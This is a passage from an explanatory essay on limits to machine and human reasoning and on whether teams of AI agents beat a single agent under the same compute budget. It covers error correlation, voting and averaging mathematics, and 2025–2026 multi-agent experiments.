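The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found a faster algorithm on 16 October 2026, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. OpenAI announced its own proof ten days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Both companies produced computer-checked versions. Human mathematicians soon simplified the argument. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes an 18-page elementary proof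 by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who had the main ideas themselves but used ChatGPT extensively.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. If the constant hidden by the *O* were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the algorithm would not beat brute force until *n* passed 65,536. At a million choices it would reduce the exponent from 1,000,000 to about 967,000, which is still far too large to be practical. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the methods already used in practical 3-SAT programs. It also doesn't improve on existing methods for other well-known NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT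 adds too many variables.

The failure of the hypothesis makes other unproved assumptions look less secure. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch gives two main reasons for believing that P ≠ NP. The first is that many people have looked for fast methods for NP-complete problems and failed. The second, which he finds more compelling, is that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would work for every problem in NP. The first reason now looks weaker, since researchers had also failed for 27 years to refute the exponential time hypothesis. The second still holds, because the new algorithm doesn't extend to the rest of NP. The belief that P is larger than NC has similar support, so it seems reasonable to keep relying on it as a conjecture.

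### Processes with no shortcut

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only general way to work out its behaviour is to follow its rules step by step. Rule 110 appears to be one such system. Its irreducibility is closely related to serial depth, and proving that no large shortcut exists would require settling the same open question of whether P and NC differ.

According to Wolfram, any irreducible system also contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that a thinker can predict without following every detail. An astronomer can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without tracking each rock on the Moon. Wolfram describes scientific progress as the discovery of more such pockets. He suggests that a bigger brain could keep more of them in mind and so model the world more precisely, though it could not overcome irreducibility.

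This seems a sensible way to divide the problem, but we usually don't know how much of a real system is reducible until someone finds a shortcut. Irreducibility also sets a minimum number of steps without limiting how fast they can be run. For example, a computer can predict tomorrow's weather by running an approximate model faster than the weather happens.

### Questions with no general method

For some questions, no method works in every case, even with unlimited time. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that takes another program, uses H to predict what that program does when given its own code, and does the opposite. When D is given its own code, it runs for ever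 if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. In any system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, proves only true statements, and has rules clear enough for a computer to check, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof. The halting problem gives one way to see why. The claim that a certain program never stops can be written as a statement about whole numbers. If every true statement of this kind had a proof, a computer could determine whether any program stops by running it while searching for a proof that it never does. One of the two would always give the answer, which would solve the halting problem, and no program can do that.

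The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that Gödel's theorem shows people can do something machines cannot, because we can see that the unprovable statement is true. But we can see this only if we know that the axioms are sound, and a machine with that knowledge could draw the same conclusion. Neither result stops a thinker from settling particular cases, and a more capable thinker could settle more of them, though never all.

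### How close these limits come to the human level

Serial depth comes closest to setting a limit not far above the individual, at least for groups. If 5 percent of a task has to happen in order, even a million people are less than 20 times as fast as one equally skilled person. But this ceiling rises with the speed of each worker. A person who makes three decisions a second for eight hours every day, in line with Wolfram's estimate of a few per second, makes about 32 million decisions a year. A language model running at 100 tokens a second writes that many tokens in under four days. A token is not equivalent to a decision, but machines can clearly get through much longer chains of steps than a person can.

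Exhaustive search makes very different thinkers look similar. One person can try every combination of about 25 yes-or-no choices in a year, and the whole world's energy would not be enough to do the same for 140. With 1,000 choices and no structure to exploit, a superintelligence could no more finish the search than a schoolchild could. When a problem does have structure, thinkers who can find it have an advantage, and nothing in complexity theory sets the limit of that ability near the human level. Neither do the halting problem and Gödel's theorem, which apply equally to every thinker.

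People already perform as well as possible on some tasks. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, and nobody can guess fair coin tosses better than chance. These tasks are either very simple or random, and we can learn little from them about medicine or engineering. Genewein and colleagues stress that superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might, for example, be unable to cure ageing. If such a system failed because of a limit in the problem, people would face that limit too, so the failure would not show that the system was close to human ability.

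## The mathematics of many agents against one on the same budget

A budget is the total computation allowed for one task, usually counted in tokens. A user can scale up by giving all of it to one agent, or scale out by dividing it among several agents that work in parallel. To justify scaling out, the team has to beat the stronger single agent that could have used the whole budget, not just one of its own members.

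### Voting when errors are independent

The oldest mathematical argument for many minds is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three agents each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. If each agent is right with probability $p$, the three-way majority is right with probability

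$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

With 11 such agents the figure rises to 92.2 percent, and with 101 to more than 99.99 percent. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions: there are two options, the number of voters is odd, the voters are equally good, each is better than chance, and their votes are independent. Some of these matter little. For example, the voters need not be equally good, and an even number only requires a rule for ties. But the voters must be better than chance. If three agents are each right only 40 percent of the time, their majority is right 35.2 percent of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

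Accurate, independent advisers often disagree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time. The majority is right in more than 99.999 percent of cases, yet at least two advisers are on each side about 61 percent of the time. Someone who consults many agents on a hard question should therefore expect some disagreement, and unanimity may mean that the agents are not independent.

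Independence is the condition that AI agents are least likely to meet. Error correlation, written $\rho$, measures how far different agents fail on the same cases. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. A simple way to picture a correlation of 0.4 is that in 40 percent of cases all the agents cast the same vote, as if only one had voted, and in the other 60 percent they vote independently. Three agents with 70 percent accuracy then reach

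$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.784 = 0.750$$

With a million agents the second part becomes 0.6 × 1, so the total is 0.88. Adding more agents can't bring the error rate below 12 percent, because in those cases all the agents cast the same wrong vote.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives an extreme example from stock trading. Three language models from different companies made calls on the same stocks, and their errors correlated at 0.96. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 64.9 percent of the time. It was right 59.9 percent of the time, about as often as a single model.

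### Why averages stop improving

The same problem affects agents that estimate a number instead of voting. Suppose each of several agents estimates a probability and is typically off by 20 percentage points. The mean squared error of one agent, $v$, is then 0.2² = 0.04. If the agents are right on average and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, we can work out the error of their average.

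The average of $N$ agents is off by the sum of their errors divided by $N$. Squaring that sum gives $N$ terms in which an agent's error multiplies itself, each worth $v$ on average. It also gives $N(N-1)$ terms in which one agent's error multiplies another's, each worth $\rho v$. Dividing by $N^2$, we get

$$\frac{Nv + N(N-1)\rho v}{N^2} = \frac{v\,(1+(N-1)\rho)}{N} = \rho v + \frac{(1-\rho)v}{N}$$

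The last term shrinks towards zero as agents join. The term $\rho v$ does not contain $N$, so no number of agents reduces it.

| Agents | Squared error, $\rho$ = 0 | Squared error, $\rho$ = 0.2 | Typical error, $\rho$ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 20 points |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.0112 | 10.6 points |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0083 | 9.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.008 | 8.9 points |

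A correlation of 0.2 sounds mild, but it makes a hundred agents worth only about five independent ones. In general, $N$ agents are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents, and this number never exceeds $1/\rho$. The formula also leaves out any mistake that all the agents make in the same direction every time. If every agent overestimates by five points, so does the average.

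This is a serious handicap on a fixed budget. Going from 10 agents to 100 takes ten times the computation but cuts the squared error by only a quarter. The hundred agents together have about a fifth of the squared error of one. A single agent given a hundred times the computation would be the better choice if its squared error fell below that level.

### Chains, stars and trees

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, built a model that adds the cost of communication to this arithmetic. It describes accuracy on yes-or-no questions by the margin, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. An agent that guesses has a margin of 0, and one that is right 52 percent of the time has a margin of 0.04. The model has four main quantities:

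- $W$ is the size of each agent's context window, in tokens.
- $\gamma$, the message fidelity, is the share of the margin that survives when one agent writes its vote into a message and another reads it. If readers misunderstand 5 percent of votes, $\gamma$ is 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9.
- $\rho$ is the error correlation between agents whose votes the same reader combines.
- $\beta$ is the single-agent exponent. One agent with budget $x$ has a margin proportional to $x^\beta$, as long as the margin is small.

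Longer messages have higher fidelity, but they use up more of the budget and more of the reader's context window.

In a chain, each agent hands its conclusion to the next. If nobody adds new evidence, each step can only lose information, and after $L$ steps the margin has been multiplied by $\gamma^L$, where $\gamma$ is the fidelity of each handover. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time has a margin of 0.6. After five handovers at a fidelity of 0.9, the margin is 0.35, which means 68 percent accuracy. A chain is therefore worthwhile only if the later agents add something of their own, such as a calculation or a search.

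In a star, all the agents report to one reader, so each vote passes through only one message. But the reader has to fit every report into its context window. If the window holds 100,000 tokens and each report takes 1,000, the star can have at most 100 agents. A larger budget can make each agent stronger, but adding a 101st would require shorter reports.

A tree gets around this by giving each reader only part of the work. If each reader combines 99 reports into one, two levels cover 9,801 agents and three cover 970,299. Large companies have managers for much the same reason. Liu and colleagues prove that the tree helps only because context windows are limited. A reader who could take in every report could work out the tree's summaries from them, and so would do at least as well.

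### When each level helps and when it hurts

At every level of a tree, combining votes strengthens a weak signal and sending messages weakens it. We can see which effect is larger in a tree where each reader takes the majority of three votes.

Suppose each vote is right 52 percent of the time. By Condorcet's formula, the majority of three independent votes is right 53 percent of the time, so the margin grows from 0.04 to 0.06. For small margins, a three-way majority always multiplies the margin by about 1.5. If the votes have error correlation $\rho$, the majority achieves this only in the share $1-\rho$ of cases where the agents vote independently. In the remaining cases it leaves the margin as it was. Messages then multiply everything by $\gamma$, so the gain per level is

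$$\alpha = \gamma\,\bigl(\rho + 1.5\,(1-\rho)\bigr)$$

With $\rho$ = 0.4, the bracket is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. The signal grows only if 1.3$\gamma$ is greater than 1, so the fidelity $\gamma$ must be above 1/1.3, or about 0.77. This means readers can misunderstand at most 11.5 percent of votes.

Liu and colleagues prove that this boundary is sharp. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, a tree with enough levels does no better than guessing, however good its agents are. If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, accuracy settles at a fixed level above chance, and it reaches 100 percent only if the messages are perfect. The table shows three trees whose agents are each right 52 percent of the time.

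| Levels | Agents | Independent, $\gamma$ = 1 | $\rho$ = 0.4, $\gamma$ = 0.9 | $\rho$ = 0.4, $\gamma$ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 243 | 64.8% | 54.4% | 51.2% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.8% | 59.4% | 50.8% |

In the middle case, accuracy would level off at 94 percent, but only with far more agents than anyone could run. In the last case, 59,049 agents together are less accurate than one alone.

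Even these figures are probably too generous for agents that run the same model. Liu and colleagues say that the correlation between votes can vary with depth, but they hold it constant across the tree to keep the mathematics manageable. Combining agents within a group removes mainly the independent part of their errors and leaves the shared part, so groups are more strongly correlated than individuals. If single agents correlate at 0.4, for example, the averages of groups of three correlate at 0.67. A tree of averages with perfect messages is equivalent to one large average, so a mistake shared by the whole team still leaves an error of $\rho v$.

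### The condition for beating one agent

A tree that strengthens the signal can still be a waste of money, because one agent would also have improved with a larger budget. To compare them, we need to know how fast each improves. In a tree where each reader combines $b$ votes, $L$ levels contain $N = b^L$ agents and multiply the margin by $\alpha^L$. This is the same as $N^s$, where

$$s = \frac{\log \alpha}{\log b}$$

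is the organisation exponent. One agent's margin grows as its budget to the power $\beta$. While margins are small, and given enough budget to cover the messages, the team does better if

$$s > \beta$$

The team must gain more from doubling its members than one agent gains from doubling its budget.

For the tree with $\rho$ = 0.4 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, $\alpha$ is 1.17 and $s$ is 0.14, so doubling the number of agents raises the margin by about 10 percent. Doubling the budget of an agent with a $\beta$ of 0.3 would raise that agent's margin by 23 percent, so increasing an agent's budget would be better than adding agents.

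The team does better with larger groups. If each reader combined 101 votes under the same conditions, $s$ would be about 0.34, because the signal would pass through fewer messages on its way up. The team could then beat an agent with a $\beta$ of 0.3, but only if each reader's context window could hold 101 reports.

No tree of majority votes can have an $s$ above one half, even with independent errors and perfect messages. The right answer's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of votes, and the chance variation in that lead grows as the square root of the number, so the ratio of lead to variation also grows only as the square root. An agent whose $\beta$ is one half or more therefore cannot lose to such a tree in the long run.

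In the model, when $s$ exceeds $\beta$, the best split of the budget gives each agent's own thinking $\beta/(s-\beta)$ times as much as its messages. With $s$ = 0.34 and $\beta$ = 0.2, that is about 1.4 times as much. Messages should get longer as the budget grows, because a larger tree gains more from each improvement in fidelity.

Liu and colleagues tested the threshold in simulations that follow the model's assumptions, and they present it as a way to diagnose what is holding a team back, not to predict exact scores. The model's main simplification is that a message carries only a yes or a no, whereas real agents can also send reasons. An agent that receives one correct proof and 99 wrong guesses can side with the proof, and a model based on counting votes doesn't capture this.

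### What messages cannot add

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) makes a more general argument that does not depend on voting. It uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, to compare one agent that has all the material for a question with a team whose final member sees only the others' messages.

Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context, and $M$ the messages that the team writes from $C$. Then

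$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Here $I(Y;C)$ is the mutual information between the answer and the context, the average number of bits someone learns about the answer by seeing the context. The messages can contain no more information about the answer than the material they summarise.

The best possible guess from the full context is at least as accurate as the best possible guess from the team's messages. Someone with the full context could write the same messages and then make the guess that the team's final member would have made. This would match the team's accuracy, and using the context directly might do better.

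This holds under three conditions. The messages must depend only on the context and random choices unrelated to the answer. The single agent must have all of that context, and it must make the best possible use of it.

The last condition is very demanding. A 600-digit number fully determines its prime factors, so a message naming one of them adds no information in the theorem's sense. Yet someone who has to factorise the number would find that message more useful than the number itself. The theorem measures information but not the work needed to extract it, and reasoning consists mostly of that work.

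*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves a related result for conversations. If all agents have the same evidence, no exchange of messages among them, however long, can add information about the answer. But *PACE* also points out that this does not show whether a conversation does better than one agent thinking longer with the same number of tokens. A real model does better when it computes more, and a conversation is one way to compute more, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

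### Ways around the theorem

If a condition fails, a team can have an advantage. The most common case is probably an agent that has all the material but uses it badly. Language models sometimes overlook facts in the middle of long texts or get distracted by irrelevant ones. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing $C$ with a damaged version of it. By the inequality, the messages still contain no more information than the original context, but they may contain more than the damaged one. Ten agents that each read one long report carefully and write a page of notes could therefore beat one agent that reads all ten reports carelessly. They could also beat a single agent if the ten reports do not fit into one context window.

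Teams also have an advantage when the evidence is in different places. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and must work out whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing two of the tosses gives no information about the answer, but knowing all three settles it, so the agents have to communicate. A single agent that sees all three tosses does at least as well, so a team helps here mainly when something prevents one agent from collecting all the evidence, such as privacy rules or the volume of data.

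Outside tools can add information that was not in the context. Running a program shows whether it works, and a search may find a missing fact. A single agent can use the same tools, so the comparison is fair only if both sides have them. But a reliable check is especially useful to a group, because it stops members from talking each other out of correct answers.

*PACE* gives a simple calculation of this danger. Suppose each round of discussion corrects 20 percent of the agents who were wrong and misleads 10 percent of those who were right. Accuracy then moves towards

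$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.1} = 67\%$$

from wherever it started. Agents who are right half the time improve to 55 percent after one round. Agents who are right 80 percent of the time fall to 76 percent, because there are many more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. If a checker lets through every correction but blocks nine out of ten harmful changes, only 1 percent of correct agents go wrong in each round, and accuracy moves towards 95 percent.

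The calculation assumes that the discussion rates stay constant, but in practice an agent is probably more likely to change its answer when more of the other agents disagree with it. The calculation still explains why the same kind of debate might help a weak model and harm a strong one.

### Why copies share their errors

Agents can also do better by making different mistakes, but copies of one model are less likely to do this because they have the same weights. If they also receive the same instructions, they differ only in the tokens they randomly pick. This randomness can lead one copy to make an arithmetic error that another avoids. But if the model learned a false fact, or consistently misreads a certain kind of question, asking it again mostly produces the same error.

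*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes this with a hidden score for each model on each question:

$$Z_j = \sqrt{r}\;U + \sqrt{1-r}\;\xi_j$$

Model $j$ fails on a question when its score $Z_j$ falls below a threshold that depends on its overall accuracy. $U$ is a random quantity that all the models share for that question, $\xi_j$ is a random quantity specific to model $j$, and $r$ sets the weight of $U$ in the score. When many agents vote, the differences in $\xi_j$ average out, but nearly all of the agents fail on a question with a very low $U$. The formula also covers different models trained on similar data, for which $r$ is lower but not zero.

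In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. By the formula for averages, unlimited copies of the one model would be worth at most 1.25 independent agents, and unlimited different models with the lower correlation about 2.4. With three answers each, the mixed team beat the single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. This small gain depended on the models being about equally good. When Chen combined models of unequal quality, the vote was usually worse than the best model alone.

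Each additional copy also adds less variety. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared agents' full written reasoning and found that it overlapped more as the number of agents rose, and less when the agents differed more. Similar wording may not mean similar errors, but it is a sign that the extra agents are exploring few new approaches.

### How correlated different models are

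Mixing models that different companies trained separately does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, examined more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, when random choice would give 33 percent. In a second set, they did so 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

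The trend is bad news for teams of future models, but it may partly reflect which questions strong models still get wrong. These are the hardest questions and those with a misleading option, and when one strong model chooses that option, others are likely to choose it too.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time, but the real panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member alone 71.8 percent. The difficulty of the questions explained only a small part of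 this gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in about 9 percent of cases.

Forecasts by language models seem to be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. A high correlation is also partly unavoidable, because the error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Two perfect forecasters would always give the same probabilities, so their errors would correlate at 1.

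Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They gave true and false claims to 15 models and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, the error correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

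| Source | Task | Error correlation | Most independent agents it allows ($1/\rho$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gorbett and colleagues, different families | True or false claims | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, same family | True or false claims | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Kohli | Relation between two sentences | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Chen, six similar models | Exam questions | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
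| Chen, one model repeatedly | Exam questions | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | Trading calls | 0.96 | 1.04 |

The studies used different models and measured errors in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. But none of the correlations is near zero, and on these tasks even a very large panel would be equivalent to no more than about four independent agents.

The lower correlation across families turned out to be worth very little. Both models accepted a false claim in 9.8 percent of cases within families and 8.9 percent across them, and with another method of reading the verdicts the rate actually rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Gorbett and colleagues explain this with a formula for the chance that two agents are both wrong. If they have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is

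$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they are both wrong in 9.8 percent of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. So two similar models that are somewhat more accurate can be wrong together less often than a more varied pair.

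### When every agent is wrong

Correlations between pairs of agents also don't determine how often all the members of a larger team are wrong together. If three agents are each wrong half the time and their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong in one case out of eight. But if the number of wrong agents is always odd, all three are wrong in one case out of four, even though any two of them still look independent. If the number is always even, any two again look independent, but the three are never all wrong.

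A team that chooses among its members' answers cannot be right if every answer is wrong. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 percent. With so few problems, the exact ratio of the observed rate to the predicted one is uncertain, but the same pattern appeared in programming. When 79 science questions came with a list of possible answers, at least one model got each of them right, but without the list every model failed on the same ten. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests probably make teams look more varied than they are.

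On many tasks, however, at least one agent has the right answer but the majority vote is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, so they often outvoted those that were right. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, so a perfect checker would have raised the group's score to 98.4 percent, well above the best model's.

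## What experiments with teams of AI agents have found

Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments, mostly on short tasks, to test whether a team of AI agents beats one agent on the same budget. Two companies have also had dozens of agents work for weeks on one very large task, but neither compared the team with a single agent on the same budget.

### Five ways to organise agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a large controlled comparison. They took nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and tested them on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Each model worked in five arrangements:

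- Single: one agent works through the whole task.
- Independent: several agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: one agent, the orchestrator, hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them.
- Decentralised: all the agents exchange messages over several rounds and try to agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

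One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools and used an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

The table shows the share of tasks that single agents completed and the relative change in that share with two kinds of team. In financial analysis, for example, a gain of 80.8 percent means the share rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

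| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did somewhat better on web tasks (+9.2 percent) and office work (+5.6 percent). Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3 percent, so teams had no general advantage or disadvantage.

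The best and worst results seem to depend on how well the work divides among agents. In financial analysis, where teams did best, one agent could read news about regulation while a second searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and did not get far with any of them. In Minecraft, where teams did worst, making a wall takes three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone in the grid, and craft. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages used up tokens that it needed for thinking. Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score, so difficulty does not seem to explain the difference.

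Coordination took up much of the teams' effort. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. On a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four therefore has little left for its own reasoning. More complicated arrangements also failed in new ways. Misread messages and conflicts over who should do what occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent in centralised teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid ones. An orchestrator did, however, help agents keep track of facts. Single agents lost track of something they had already established at a rate of 16 to 25 percent, compared with 8 percent for centralised teams.

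Kim and colleagues also report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in independent teams and only 4.4 times in centralised ones, where the orchestrator can catch mistakes before they spread. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work followed from failures of coordination, not of how often the teams failed. Single agents failed 53 percent of tasks on average and centralised teams 54 percent. Independent teams, which lack central checking, failed 63 percent, about a fifth more than single agents.

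The matched budgets also did not make total token use equal. Single agents and centralised teams completed nearly the same share of tasks, but single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. The teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, probably because the budgets covered reasoning but not the messages between agents. This makes the teams' losses more convincing and their gains less so.

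### The 45 percent rule

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts performance from features such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. According to this formula, adding agents helps when a single agent completes less than about 45 percent of the tasks and hurts when it completes more. This is plausible because an agent that usually succeeds leaves few errors for others to fix, but coordinating the team takes just as much work.

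The rule did well in some tests. On the two programming benchmarks, it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. The formula also picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the combinations the researchers had held back, compared with 20 percent for a random choice.

But the formula explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance among combinations it was not fitted to (an R² of 0.373). A much simpler formula, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36 percent, so the detailed measurements of coordination added almost nothing. The term that produces the 45 percent threshold is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The finding that holds up best is that systems do better on tasks where single agents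 do better, which is unsurprising and does not show that strong agents gain less from a team. Some results are also exceptions to the threshold. Centralised teams did much worse than single agents on the command-line tasks, even though single agents completed only 34.4 percent of them, and decentralised teams did slightly better on the office tasks, where single agents completed 62.9 percent.

The models are also old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and at the rate METR measured, time horizons have grown more than tenfold since then. If the rule is right, today's models should gain less from teams on these benchmarks, but people can also give them harder tasks that a single agent still mostly fails.

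In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A language model played the customer in about 7,950 conversations. The single agent did everything itself. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the company's database and a third advised on company policy, all running on the same model. The researchers limited the number of tokens the team could write, based on how many the single agent used.

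The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. Its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 44). In two cases the single agent was weak enough that the rule predicted a team would help, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The policy adviser was supposed to prevent wrong changes to the database, but Yang and Shi detected no reduction in them. Compared with the single agent, the team more often ran out of tokens or did nothing.

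This team had a serious flaw, however. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent did not exactly follow about three quarters of the orchestrator's orders for changes. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run the full experiment with it. The result also depended on which model played the simulated customer, since changing it turned the team's tie into a 10-point win. The experiment is good evidence that the 45 percent rule does not automatically carry over to new settings, but weaker evidence that a well-built team would fail at customer service.

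### Equal thinking, and equal samples

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more directly in the experiments that accompany their argument from information theory. They counted only thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Four models answered questions that required linking several facts, either alone or in one of five kinds of team. In one, a planner split the question into steps for a series of agents. In the other four, the agents worked on separate parts, took different roles, debated, or answered independently for a judge to choose among them.

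At every thinking-token budget except the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0 percent correct, debating teams 38.0 percent and teams that worked in steps 37.6 percent. With 100 tokens, debating teams beat single agents by 37.0 to 29.0 percent, but 100 tokens were too few for any system to reason usefully.

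Some differences were larger than the averages. With a budget of 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 60 percent of one set of questions correctly alone and 66 percent in a debate. Tran and Kiela warn that the budgets for Gemini were not equal in practice. A single Gemini agent stopped showing new reasoning well before it reached its limit, while a team made several calls to the model and produced more reasoning under the same nominal budget.

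A team can also seem to benefit from discussion when it actually benefits from having several answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore separates three ways to use computation: more samples, where a model answers several times and the majority answer is chosen; more thinking, where one agent reasons for longer; and more agents, the only one that involves coordination, where at least one agent reads what another has written.

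The clearest example in this analysis comes from a 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues. A single agent's answer was right 67.0 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among five agents' initial answers was right 74.7 percent of the time. After the same five agents debated for two rounds, they were right 71.5 percent of the time, so the debate undid part of the gain from having several answers.

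Debate also costs more than it seems to. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and in each later round every agent reads the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

separate answers. Here $r$ is the length of an answer as a share of prompt and answer together. The first term counts the answers that the agents write, and the second counts what they read. For five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt ($r$ = 0.5), $k$ is 10 + 10 = 20. A fair comparison would therefore be a vote among 20 answers, and this debate lost to a vote among five.

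Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern across nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer from one agent, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with a vote among several answers. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below baselines that used several samples or the same budget as the team.

In theory, teams are most likely to help when each agent holds different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with an open-weight model on a hidden-profile task, in which no agent has all the facts. The debating agents did better than a pool of separate answers that used less compute. But they did worse than agents that received irrelevant messages, and worse than random guessing among the four options. So the agents had useful information to share but could not use it. The test covered one model on one kind of task, and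 stronger models may well do better.

### One agent with many roles

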